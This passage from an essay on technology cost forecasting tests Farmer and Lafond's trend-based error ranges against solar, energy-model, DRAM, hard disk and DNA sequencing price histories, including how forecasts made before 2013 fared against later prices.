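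The value of 0.63 probably also makes up for other faults in the model, such as changes in the underlying rate of progress. Lafond and colleagues say that one purpose of the correlated noise is to "increase theoretical forecast errors so that they match the empirical forecast errors". When they chose the equivalent parameter for Wright-type forecasts by matching errors, the best value was about 0.4 but changed with the window and the maximum horizon, which a true constant would not do. They instead used averages of the single-series estimates, and used a θ of 0.23 for their Moore-type solar forecast.

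The central forecast is the same with either value of θ, because Farmer and Lafond always extended the plain average of past changes. They tried using the correlation to improve the forecasts, but it reduced the squared error by only a few percent, even one year ahead. So θ is best understood as a factor that widens the error range, based on how wrong earlier forecasts were.

### Longer windows and longer horizons

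Farmer and Lafond used only five yearly changes, mainly to get as many test forecasts as possible. The longest window is best if the rate of improvement is constant, but a short window would do better if the rate changed often, because old data would be misleading.

Forecast errors fell each time the window grew, from 4 changes to 8, 12 and 16, by about as much as the formula predicted for a constant drift and volatility. This is some of the better evidence in the study that trends persist, but it comes from only 20 of the 53 technologies, because a window of 16 requires at least 18 yearly prices. Windows of up to 35 changes gave similar results, though only five technologies had enough data for the longest.

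Part of the measured improvement came from how Farmer and Lafond scaled the errors. They compared squared errors after dividing them by the estimated volatility, and a longer window makes that estimate steadier. For a ten-year forecast with independent shocks, lengthening the window from 4 changes to 16 should cut the scaled squared error from 105 to 19. The expected squared error of the forecast itself falls much less, from 35 to 16 times K², though that is still a large improvement.

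The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons the errors tended to be positive, meaning that progress was slower than forecast. The evidence for this is weak, because only 20 series are long enough to test a 12-year forecast and nine to test a 20-year one. The American milk series alone accounts for 54 of the 121 possible 20-year forecasts.

One reason to expect such a slowdown is that a product's cost often has several parts, and the parts that get cheaper fastest become a smaller share of the total. Wind power is an example (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*). Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls by a smaller percentage each year. If this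 is common, a range centred on the old trend will be centred too low in later decades.

### A ten-year range for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, using all 33 yearly price changes up to 2013. The latest price was $0.82 a watt, the drift was −0.10 and the volatility 0.15. Their full formula replaces the basic error term, τ + τ²/m, with

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]/(1 + θ²)

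For a price ten years ahead, in 2013 dollars, the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Median price, 0.82·exp(−0.10 × 10) | $0.30 |
| Basic error term, 10 + 10²/33 | 13.0 |
| Error term with θ = 0.63 | 23.5 |
| Error variance, 23.5 × 0.15² | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation | 0.73 |
| Error factor at two standard deviations | 4.3 |
| Range, from $0.30/4.3 to $0.30 × 4.3 | $0.07 to $1.29 |

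The range should contain the true price about 95% of the time. Its top is well above the 2013 price, despite three decades of falling prices. Solar prices had moved far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimated volatility. Farmer and Lafond noted that individual experts had given much narrower ranges, although those were for the cost of solar electricity, not modules alone. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the cost of modules in 2023 at about $0.26 a watt, in 2020 dollars.

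The width depends heavily on θ. The following table shows the same calculation with independent shocks and with the value of θ that Lafond and colleagues later preferred.

| θ | Range after ten years | Chance that the price is above $0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.10 to $0.89 | 3% |
| 0.23 | $0.08 to $1.08 | 6% |
| 0.63 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 8% |

The amount of data matters even more. With θ at 0.63 and the same drift and volatility, but only five past changes, the range would run from $0.04 to $2.56, and uncertainty about the volatility would widen it further. Someone with five years of prices could say little more than that the price would probably fall.

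The $0.30 figure is the median of the possible prices. Their average, which also matters to a buyer planning a budget, is higher, at about $0.39, because prices can rise further above the median than they can fall below it.

Farmer and Lafond used the same arithmetic to compare solar with a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and had no tendency to get cheaper. The median forecast for solar's price reaches the rival's price after about 11 years, so at that point solar has an even chance of being cheaper. If the rival's price never moved, solar's chance would rise to only 78% after 20 years, because the uncertainty about solar prices grows along with the expected fall.

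### Technologies that the test left out

The evidence supports the error formula well for the 53 technologies as a group. Whether the formula applies to other technologies depends on how these 53 were selected.

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 series, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, corn and refined sugar, because their improvement over the full record was not statistically significant at the 10% level. With a five-year window, these series could have added 1,717 hindcasts, about a fifth as many as the remaining series supplied.

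The filter removed some improving technologies as well as stagnant ones. To pass, a series of 17 prices had to have an average yearly fall of more than about a third of its volatility. The cost of Brazilian ethanol fell by about 5% a year on average, but too erratically to pass.

A forecaster in the past could not have applied this filter, because it requires knowing how the series ended. For example, a product's log cost might fall by 0.10 a year for ten years and then rise by 0.06 a year for ten more. In year 10 the product would have looked like an excellent example of steady progress, but a forecast made then for year 20 would have been too low by a factor of five. Over the full 20 years, its log cost falls by an average of only 0.02 a year, which is not statistically significant, so the filter would remove the product and this error.

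A steadily rising cost would damage the forecasts less than a reversal, because the method extends whatever drift it finds, upwards or downwards. In principle it could forecast the rise in nuclear costs reasonably well. An example of a reversal is the cost of building coal power plants, which fell for decades and then began to rise in about 1980. Farmer and Lafond did not report errors for the 13 dropped series, so the effect of leaving them out is unknown.

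An earlier and probably larger selection favoured improving technologies before anyone ran a test. About 80% of the original series were improving, but Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for "the vast majority of technologies". They give the example of carbon capture and storage, whose costs have not declined in 50 years of commercial use. They also use a different kind of model for oil, coal and gas, because the prices of these fuels fluctuate around a level. A forecaster therefore has to decide first whether a technology belongs in the improving group, and the pooled errors don't include the errors that result from deciding wrongly.

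The collection over-represents improving technologies, partly because failures leave few records. Clancy points out in *How useful are learning curves, really?* that people forget young technologies that don't get cheaper, because these never find a mass market. Nobody then compiles 20 years of their prices. Lafond and colleagues think a biased sample almost certainly explains the old rule of thumb that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, by Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, also lists data selection bias among the common faults of energy forecasting.

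Survivorship bias matters less for a technology that already has a large market and decades of falling prices, as solar modules did in 2013, because it has already succeeded in much the same way as the 53 technologies in the collection. The bias is a bigger problem for a new product with only three or four promising years behind it, because many products with such a start may have stalled, and the collection contains hardly any of them.

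### Milk, chemicals and the robustness checks

The 53 technologies also contribute very different numbers of forecasts because their series differ in length. The counts below cover forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

| Series | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American milk | 1,270 | 20% |
| Primary aluminium, primary magnesium, transistors, DRAM and solar modules | 2,230 | 35% |
| The other 47 | 2,891 | 45% |

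The milk series measures performance rather than cost. Farmer and Lafond checked whether a few long series had produced the result by giving every technology equal weight, and found no qualitative change. They also repeated the analysis 10,000 times on random halves of the technologies, and the errors grew with the horizon in the same way. These checks largely resolve the concern.

Tests on random halves of the collection do not address the worry that so many of the technologies are chemicals, because a random half contains about 19 chemicals out of 26 series on average, much like the whole. Farmer and Lafond also did not fit θ on one half and test it on the other, which would have shown whether 0.63 works on technologies not used to choose it.

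The many chemical records from the 1972 Boston Consulting Group book cover the same post-war years. Producers of plastics and solvents shared raw materials, customers and business cycles, so their costs probably rose and fell together. The simulations treated each technology's shocks as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The records also stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the price of the industry's main raw material, so they exclude much harder tests, such as a 1968 forecast of the cost of polyethylene in 1975.

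Farmer and Lafond partly account for broken trends because they left several clear structural breaks in their data. Their measured errors therefore include the effect of breaks that large and that frequent, which is an advantage over an error range based only on how well a line fits the past. But the errors reflect only breaks that occurred in surviving series during the recorded years. A break severe enough to wipe out a technology's overall improvement would have put its series among the 13 that they dropped.

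The reply about poor data, that cleaner records would make the forecasts more accurate, is probably right, but it doesn't follow that the error formula would fit better. If someone records one year's price 10% too high, the series shows a false jump followed by a false drop. Both raise the estimated volatility, so the formula predicts larger errors at every later horizon, although the true cost has not changed. Such noise can make the forecasts worse while making the predicted ranges look safer than they would with clean data.

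The formula leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of data. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a survey of published estimates of how much costs fall with each doubling of deployment. For solar power, 13 studies gave figures from 10% to 47%. For onshore wind, 12 studies ranged from a fall of 32% to a rise of 11%. The studies covered different regions and periods, and some used prices where others used costs. The term τ²/m allows for the chance that a short record misrepresents the true drift, but not for uncertainty about which record to use. Two forecasters with different wind data could therefore both apply the formula correctly and get ranges centred on very different trends.

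Gambhir and colleagues also object to the whole approach because the processes that lower costs in future may differ from those that lowered them in the past. They want forecasters to study the research, policies and markets behind each technology, and they suggest that neglecting these led to forecasts that were too optimistic about nuclear power and too pessimistic about offshore wind. Farmer and Lafond accept that every technology has its own story, and they expect causal theories to eventually improve forecasts. Their hindcasts provide a benchmark for such theories, which are useful for forecasting only if their errors on unseen years are smaller than those of a method that uses only the technology's past costs.

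## Energy cost forecasts checked against later prices

People who run a hindcast already know how costs turned out, which can influence their choices. Farmer and Lafond, for example, chose a θ of 0.63 after seeing the errors it was meant to explain. A forecast published in advance is a stricter test, and both Nagy's group and Farmer and Lafond published forecasts for solar power, with ranges.

### Two solar forecasts

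In a 2013 paper, Nagy and colleagues made a Moore-type forecast of the cost of electricity from household solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Their price data stopped in 2009, so three of the eleven years to 2020 had already passed when the paper came out.

These ranges extend one typical error on either side of the forecast, a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030, so they are narrower than prediction intervals. If log errors follow a bell curve, about half of outcomes should fall outside them. A cost of 13 cents in 2020 would therefore not have been very surprising.

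The forecast also assumed that prices would return to their earlier trend. Expensive materials had pushed solar prices up in the years before 2009, so the trend line that Nagy and colleagues extended was well below the latest price. Industry experts expected the rise to be temporary too.

Solar electricity has no single world price to compare with the forecast, because its cost depends on sunshine, interest rates and local installation costs. A rough average can be estimated from two published figures. Farmer and Lafond quote a global value of 17.7 cents for 2013 from the International Energy Agency (IEA), and Way and colleagues report that the cost of building solar systems fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. At that rate, 17.7 cents would fall to 5.7 by 2020. If the global value mainly reflects large plants, household solar electricity would have cost about 8.5 cents, since Nagy and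 colleagues put the cost from large plants at about two-thirds of the household cost.

That is inside the range and 1.4 times the central forecast. It is only an estimate, since it assumes that costs fell steadily and that interest rates and sunshine stayed the same. Inflation matters less, because American consumer prices rose only about 9% between 2009 and 2013. Household solar electricity probably cost more than 12 cents in countries with little sun or expensive installation.

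Solar modules allow a cleaner test because they have a price per watt. The table below compares Farmer and Lafond's ten-year forecast and 95% range with the price in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put that price at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in the 2013 dollars used in the forecast.

| Forecast | Central value | Range | Later cost | Error of the central value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues, household electricity in 2020 | 6 cents/kWh | 3 to 12 cents | About 8.5 cents (rough estimate) | 1.4 times too low |
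| Farmer and Lafond, modules in 2023 | $0.30/watt | $0.07 to $1.29 | About $0.23 | 1.3 times too high |

The module price was about a third of a standard deviation below the forecast's median, and the forecast had given a 36% chance of a price that low or lower. Extending the trend was much more accurate than assuming the price would stay at its 2013 level of $0.82, which would have been wrong by a factor of 3.5.

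The result is much weaker evidence about whether the range was the right width, because a range one-fifth as wide, on a log scale, would also have contained $0.23. Prices in later years are even less likely to fall outside the range. For 2026, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a median of $0.22 and a range of $0.04 to $1.26, so modules would have to lose more than four-fifths of their 2023 price, or cost more than five times as much, to fall outside it.

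Some experts also did well on solar modules. Farmer and Lafond cite a 2008 survey in which experts estimated the probability that modules would cost less than $0.30 a watt in 2030. They found the estimates broadly comparable with their own forecast, which implies a probability of about 75%. The price was already below $0.30 a watt in 2023.

### Trend rules against experts

Finding out whether trend rules usually beat experts requires testing more than one technology. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both on six energy technologies that had recorded costs as well as expert forecasts. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, structured surveys in which specialists give a range of possible costs.

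According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the study's database contains 25 sets of expert forecasts, from surveys conducted between 2007 and 2016, and 25 sets of observed costs. The database covers 32 technologies, but most lacked the data needed to compare forecasts with observed costs.

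Meng and colleagues compared the experts with four trend methods of the Moore and Wright types. Each method used data up to a past year to forecast the cost in 2019, at most ten years ahead. Each forecast gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so calibrated ranges would contain the true cost nine times out of ten.

The trend methods' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, although some trend methods did better than others. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the actual cost, and the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the trend methods in a separate set of forecasts for 2030. But the trend methods' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, which wider ranges cannot explain.

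Six technologies are a small sample. If trend methods and experts were equally good and the six results were independent, the trend methods would still win at least five times about 11% of the time. The results were not independent, because energy technologies share policies, suppliers and customers. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that trend methods are better in most cases.

The comparison also gave the trend methods an advantage. The experts gave their answers years before 2019, whereas Meng and colleagues calculated the trend forecasts afterwards, using only the earlier data. Researchers had developed the trend methods partly by studying which rules had worked on past costs, including those of solar modules. This advantage is probably small compared with the difference in how often the experts' ranges and the trend methods' ranges contained the outcome, but only testing forecasts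 published in advance can remove it.

Experts and trend methods both underestimated progress for five of the six technologies, with median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. In the 53-technology test, by contrast, there was a weak tendency for progress at long horizons to be slower than forecast.

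Forecast errors for different technologies also do not cancel out when they share a cause. If a government adds up the forecast costs of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries and treats the errors as independent, its range for the total will be too narrow, because a policy or supply shortage that affects one technology often affects the others.

Wind power costs fell much faster than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts expected costs to fall a further 37% to 49% by 2050, which would put costs about 50% below the 2015 predictions, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. A random-walk forecast makes part of this downward revision automatically because it starts from the latest cost.

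Forecasting the cost of emerging technologies still requires experts. Trend methods need a record of past costs, and CMCC points out that expert opinion is often the only information available for these technologies.

Meng and colleagues published cost forecasts for ten technologies in 2030, which will allow a fairer comparison between trend methods and experts because nobody knew the outcomes at the time. The trend methods forecast lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies (those built from many similar units) and higher costs for less modular ones.

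### Giving Wright's rule a range

A Wright-type curve normally gives a single cost for each level of production. Way and colleagues used a version that Lafond and colleagues had developed to give a probability for each possible cost, and applied it to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, the machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. The yearly change in log cost is

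log c(t) − log c(t − 1) = −w·[log x(t) − log x(t − 1)] + u(t) + ρ·u(t − 1)

Here c is cost, x is cumulative production, w is the steepness of the curve and u is a random shock. A fraction ρ of each shock recurs the following year, as with Farmer and Lafond's θ.

Suppose a product costs $100, w is 0.38 and cumulative production rises by 25% a year. Without shocks, the cost falls to about $92 after one year. If a shortage adds a shock of 0.10 to log cost, the cost rises to about $101.50. In the second year, rising production lowers log cost by 0.085, but 0.019 of the earlier shock recurs, so the cost falls only to about $95. A computer can repeat this calculation many times with different random shocks, and the spread of the results gives the range.

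Way and colleagues estimated w and the size of the shocks separately for each technology, but for ρ they used Lafond and colleagues' average estimate, 0.19, for all of them. By the approximate error formula, this makes the ranges about 10% narrower on a log scale than they would be with 0.4, the value that best matched past forecast errors.

Way and colleagues also ran hindcasts on their four technologies, using the production figures that followed each forecast. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries were within the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, but their ranges were much wider because the record was short and volatile.

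Future production is unknown, so Way and colleagues wrote three scenarios. The fast one replaces fossil fuels by around 2050, the slow one by around 2070, and in the third, fossil fuels remain dominant. In the fast scenario, the 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, a factor of 20.

Way and colleagues calculated a probability of about 80% that their fast scenario would cost less than continuing with fossil fuels. This figure includes uncertainty about the cost of each technology, but not about whether the world will build as much of each as the scenario assumes. They call the scenario subjective and say that staying on such a path will probably require policies that support demand. They repeated the analysis with Moore's rule and reached similar conclusions.

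### The record of energy models

Governments usually plan with larger models than these. Integrated assessment models combine energy, the economy and the climate, and the United Nations climate panel uses results from many of them. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all made by nine modelling teams in one comparison project.

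The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. The table compares the effects of these rates over a decade and includes a steady 10% annual fall, which is roughly the long-term trend in solar costs.

| Yearly fall | Cost in 2020 as a share of 2010 | How many times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6%, the average projection | 77% | 3.9 |
| 6%, faster than every projection | 54% | 2.7 |
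| 10%, the long-term trend | 35% | 1.8 |
| 15%, the actual fall | 20% | – |

Simple extrapolation would also have underestimated progress in that decade, but by much less. Way and colleagues also mention a forecast that was actually published in advance, in 2010. It used a simple Wright-type curve and predicted the 2020 cost of solar power far better than any integrated assessment model or IEA projection of the time.

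Policy assumptions explain some of the gap. Many modellers would object that a projection is not a forecast, because it describes what would happen under stated policies, and a scenario with weak climate policy will have few solar panels and therefore less progress. But Way and colleagues also compared actual costs with a selection of the most optimistic projections, from scenarios with strong climate policies and rapid innovation, and those projections were consistently too high as well. Some of the projections that start from 2010 were published years later, so their modellers had information that a forecaster in 2010 lacked.

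The models were too pessimistic partly because modellers had added limits by hand. Many of the models use Wright's rule, so building more solar makes it cheaper, which leads the model to add still more. If the model also assumes perfect knowledge of the future, it may project solar being built faster than any real industry could build it. To prevent this, modellers limit how fast deployment can grow and set a floor cost, below which the technology's cost can never fall.

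A floor cost assumes that progress will stop at a known point. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen through the floors in published models, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors. Floors always push forecasts towards higher costs and less deployment. A floor set too high rules out low costs completely, whereas a forecaster can allow for a possible slowdown by widening the forecast range on both sides.

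The 2,905 projections came from only nine teams that shared many assumptions, so they should not be counted as separate failures. Solar power was an unusually hard case for these models. Way and colleagues say that such projections are better for mature technologies such as fossil fuels, whose prices have no strong downward trend to miss.

### Costs since 2020

Way and colleagues' analysis uses observed costs up to 2020, so costs in later years test their forecasts. By the time they published in 2022, shortages of important materials had raised solar costs, as in the mid-2000s. They argued that their forecast ranges allowed for such episodes because the historical data included them.

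The shortage seems to have had no lasting effect on the trend, since module prices fell by an average of nearly 12% a year from 2013 to 2023. This supports Way and colleagues' forecast of continued progress, but it does not directly test their solar forecast, which is for the cost of electricity.

*Clean technology cost projections*, a dataset published in October 2025, reports that recent studies still find many projections too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. This favours trend forecasts over the older kind of projection, but it does not show how accurate any particular trend forecast was.

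Even complete prices up to 2026 would be a weak test of the 95% ranges. Suppose solar costs fall by 10% a year from 2020, with the volatility of 0.15 that Farmer and Lafond measured for modules, 40 past changes and a ρ of 0.19. The range for 2026 runs from about a fifth of the 2020 cost to a third above it, so costs could stop falling in 2020 and still be inside the range in 2026. Six years of data cannot show that a range has the right width, though they can reveal a very bad forecast, such as a floor cost that prices have already fallen below.

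### Choosing technologies that had already succeeded

Way and colleagues chose solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers partly for their strong, well-documented trends of progress, so their hindcasts also have the survivorship bias found in the 53-technology collection.

The forecasts published in advance are less open to this objection, because nobody in 2013 could have chosen solar modules based on their prices over the next ten years. There is still some selection, since solar forecasts attract attention partly because solar power succeeded. A cleaner test would be to publish forecasts on the same day for every technology with enough data and score them all later.

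Way and colleagues applied their Wright-type method to nuclear power, hydropower and biomass power, whose costs have been flat or rising. Like a Moore-type forecast, the method extends rising cost trends as readily as falling ones, but it cannot predict which improving technologies will soon stop improving.

Baumgartner and colleagues, including Way, Ives and Farmer from the Way study, argue that overfitting, biased selection of data and ad hoc assumptions have led to unreliable conclusions in energy modelling. They examine in detail a recent model of how fast solar and wind power will spread. They recommend stricter tests that check models statistically against data not used to build them and measure how reliable the forecasts are.

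Way and colleagues' work meets this standard only partly. Their cost rule passed a test on about 50 technologies, and they avoided extra constants and floor costs. But their deployment scenarios, on which every future cost depends, have not passed a similar test. Trend methods also did well in studies by people who had helped develop them, including Meng and colleagues' comparison with experts, which Way co-wrote. Independent forecasters could repeat that comparison because its data are public.

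### Subsidies and local costs

Forecasts that extend the past trend in solar and wind costs also assume that governments will keep supporting these technologies as they have for decades. Meng and colleagues think widespread policies helped make progress faster than either experts or trend methods expected. If governments withdrew their support, costs might fall more slowly than forecast.

A Wright-type forecast accounts for some of policy's effect on costs, because it predicts that costs will fall more slowly if the end of subsidies slows production. But policy can affect costs in other ways, such as by paying for research or making loans cheaper, and cumulative production reflects these only indirectly.

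The choice of cost measure also matters. The cost of solar electricity depends heavily on interest rates, because most of the money is spent before any power is sold. Repaying the cost of a solar farm over 25 years takes about 32% more per year at an interest rate of 8% than at 5%. That increase would cancel about two and a half years of cost declines at 10% a year, even if module prices had not changed. A forecaster who checked an electricity cost forecast against module prices would miss this increase.

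National costs can also differ greatly from the world average. Way and colleagues report that solar power costs at the 95th percentile worldwide have historically fallen to the level of the 5th percentile in less than a decade. They take this as a sign that progress soon overcomes regional differences. But costs that fall 10% a year drop by a factor of 2.9 in a decade. For a buyer in an expensive country, the gap between the local cost and the world average could therefore be larger than the ten-year module forecast's error, a factor of 1.3.

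Electrolyser costs are also hard to forecast because a plant needs pumps, power equipment, engineering and construction as well as the stack, the part that splits water. *The structure of technological learning* shows that reasonable ways of dividing up these costs can give very different forecasts, even with the same rate of learning. Suppose each doubling of experience cuts cost by 20%. The cost falls by 67% if builders everywhere learn from one another and world production doubles five times, but by 36% if builders in one country learn only from their own projects and those double twice.

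The world average is a sensible basis for forecasting module prices, because factories ship modules everywhere. A national forecast of installation costs needs national data, because those costs depend on local wages, permits and experience. National records are usually shorter, so the forecast range should be wider.

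## Transistors, memory chips, disks and DNA sequencing

Solar prices fell by about 10% a year, which is fast for an energy technology but slow compared with computing. Of the 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond tested, five got cheaper by 30% a year or more, and the others by about 11% at most. These five are the closest historical comparison for AI.

| Technology | Drift μ | Yearly fall in cost | Volatility K | Years of data |
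|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 57% | 0.83 | 13 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 44% | 0.32 | 20 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 39% | 0.24 | 38 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 36% | 0.38 | 37 |
| Laser diodes | −0.36 | 30% | 0.29 | 13 |

The time the cost takes to halve is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the size of the drift. The halving time is 1.4 years for transistors and ten months for DNA sequencing, compared with about seven years for solar modules.

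Estimates from 13-year series are fragile. When Lafond and colleagues used one year less of laser diode data, the drift went from −0.36 to −0.29 and the volatility from 0.29 to 0.20. Over ten years, that difference in drift nearly doubles the forecast cost.

### Faster technologies are less predictable

Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the speed of improvement, roughly along the line

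K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost)

A technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year should have a volatility of about 0.10, and one that falls by 0.50 a volatility of about 0.40. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility (R² = 0.87), but the five fast technologies have a large influence on it. Refitting it to the rounded figures that Farmer and Lafond published shows how large:

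| Technologies included | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| All except DNA sequencing | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| All except the five fastest | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The link also exists among the 48 slower technologies, so it is not due only to the fast ones. But it is much looser there, and no technology has a yearly fall between 0.12 and 0.36. At high speeds, the slope depends heavily on DNA sequencing alone. For a technology improving as fast as DNA sequencing, the line predicts a volatility of 0.66 with DNA sequencing included and 0.51 without it.

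Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect a link between faster improvement and higher volatility. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. Their selection of technologies probably contributes too, because the filter for significant improvement removed slow but volatile series such as American corn (a yearly fall of 0.02 and a volatility of 0.17) and onshore gas pipelines (0.02 and 0.14). The filter doesn't explain the absence of fast technologies with low volatility, which would have passed easily.

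Higher volatility makes the future price harder to predict, but not necessarily the direction of change. Given DRAM's drift, its volatility and 36 past changes, the error formula gives a ten-year 95% range from about a fortieth of the median to 40 times the median. The median is one-ninetieth of the starting price, so even the top of the range is less than half the starting price. The solar range was much narrower, but its top was above the starting price.

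### The break in DNA sequencing

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds. Its figures, reproduced in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, show that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007. Over the next year it fell another 95%, to $343,000.

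The centres had changed machines. According to NHGRI, the figures up to October 2007 are for the older Sanger method, and those from January 2008 are for "second-generation" machines. These produced shorter fragments, so the centres had to read each genome 10 to 30 times instead of six, but the cost still fell sharply. Part of the fall comes from a change in definition, because the later figures assume that an existing human genome is available to guide the assembly of the fragments.

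The fall continued until about 2011 and then nearly stopped. The following table shows two five-year hindcasts, one from just before the break and one from the end of the rapid fall. Each uses the five most recent yearly changes, and the ranges use a θ of 0.63 and the Student distribution.

| Step | Forecast made in October 2007 | Forecast made in October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost five years earlier | $61.4 million | $10.5 million |
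| Latest cost | $7.15 million | $7,743 |
| Average yearly change in log cost | −0.43 | −1.44 |
| Volatility | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Forecast for five years later | $831,000 | $5.72 |
| Actual cost | $6,618 | About $1,245 |
| Error factor | 126 times too high | 218 times too low |
| 95% range | $86,000 to $8 million | Less than a cent to $430,000 |

The first forecast failed. Costs had been falling fairly steadily, so the formula gave a narrow range and only about a 1 in 250 chance of an error that large. The earlier prices contained no sign that a different kind of machine was about to arrive. The second forecast had a larger error, but the actual cost was well inside its range because the break had raised the estimated volatility fivefold. That range ran from less than a cent to $430,000, which is too wide to be useful to anyone planning a laboratory's budget.

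The size of the error depends heavily on the exact date of the forecast. A forecast made in October 2008, with four slow years and one very fast one in its window, would have been too low by a factor of only 1.7 for 2013. Forecasts made in 2009 and 2010 would have been too low by a factor of about 20 after five years.

The break also inflates the volatility, which Farmer and Lafond's table lists as 0.83. The year to October 2008 alone accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, and without it the volatility would be about 0.47. One change of machines is therefore responsible for much of the height of the point that does most to steepen the drift-volatility line.

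This episode has little effect on the pooled error rates because, with a five-year window, DNA sequencing accounts for only 28 of the 6,391 hindcasts. All five fast technologies together account for 1,041, and 880 of those come from transistors and DRAM.

### What happened after 2013

Farmer and Lafond's data end in 2013 at the latest, so later prices allow a test on new data. The forecasts below extend the long-term trends from late-2013 prices. The volatilities and numbers of past changes come from Farmer and Lafond's dataset.

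The 2013 and 2022 prices for memory and disks come from DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, an American technical college's list of approximate retail prices. The 2026 memory price is for a 32-gigabyte kit and comes from Battlepenguin's blog post *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026). The 2026 disk price comes from Kretzschmar's *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (2026), which priced a 20-terabyte drive in the November sales.

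| Technology and 2013 price | Outcome date | Forecast | Actual | Times too low | Top of 95% range | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing, $5,096 a genome | May 2022 | $4.50 | $562 | 125 | $50,000 | Yes |
| DRAM, $10 a gigabyte | September 2022 | $0.19 | $3.15 | 17 | $5.80 | Yes |
| DRAM | March 2026 | $0.04 | $11.56 | 300 | $2.70 | No |
| Hard disks, $50 a terabyte | September 2022 | $0.30 | $19 | 64 | $7.50 | No |
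| Hard disks | November 2026 | $0.03 | $27.50 | 1,000 | $1.80 | No |

Every forecast was too low, by much more than the factor of 1.3 for solar modules. The actual prices are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would reduce the memory and disk errors by about a fifth to a third, but would not change any result in the last column.

**DNA sequencing.** The cost per genome stayed between about $1,000 and $1,850 for most of 2016 to 2019, then fell to around $500 or $600. It still fell in steps, and the largest, from $4,211 to $1,363 in one quarter of 2015, coincided with another new generation of machines. The cost table repeats two 2015 values in 2016, so its later dates may be up to a year late. Even if they are, the forecast would still be about 55 times too low.

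The official series ends in May 2022. A guide for biologists, *Sequencing Costs* (2025), gives a price of about $3 per billion bases for August 2025. Reading a human genome 30 times over would cost about $270 at that price, excluding sample preparation and other costs that NHGRI includes. Even this partial cost is more than 800 times what the old trend implied for that date.

**DRAM.** The fall in DRAM prices had begun to slow before 2013. Bergal (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that the price of a gigabyte fell by about 36% a year between 1957 and 2020, the same rate as in Farmer and Lafond's data, but by only 15% a year from 2010.

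The starting date determines whether the 2022 price falls inside the range. Memory was unusually expensive in November 2013, at $10 a gigabyte, up from $4.50 that January. A forecast from the January price would have been 54 times too low for September 2022, putting the actual price outside the range.

**Hard disks** are the clearest failure, because their price was already outside the range in 2022, before any shortage. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* reports that prices fell tenfold every 4.6 years over the long run, but changed little between 2011 and 2015. The prices Kretzschmar paid fell only about 6% a year between 2018 and 2024, from $18 to $12.50 a terabyte.

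A forecaster who used only recent prices would have done much better on memory and disks. According to DigiPen's list, both prices fell by 16% or 17% a year between November 2008 and November 2013. Extending those rates to September 2022 gives $1.85 for a gigabyte of memory and $10.70 for a terabyte of disk. These forecasts are too low by factors of 1.7 and 1.8, compared with 17 and 64 for the forecasts based on the long record. Longer windows gave smaller errors in Farmer and Lafond's tests, but here the rate had changed, and most of the long record came from before the change.

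Using a short window does not always improve a forecast. For DNA sequencing, a forecast based on the five changes up to October 2013 would have been just as bad as one based on the full record, because those five changes still include most of the rapid fall and so have almost the same average.

### The memory shortage

In September 2025, memory at $2.69 a gigabyte was still just inside the range forecast from 2013. Six months later, the same blogger's kit cost more than four times as much. The formula had given roughly a 1 in 200 chance of a price that high by then. Before adjusting for inflation, a gigabyte cost more than it had in 2013.

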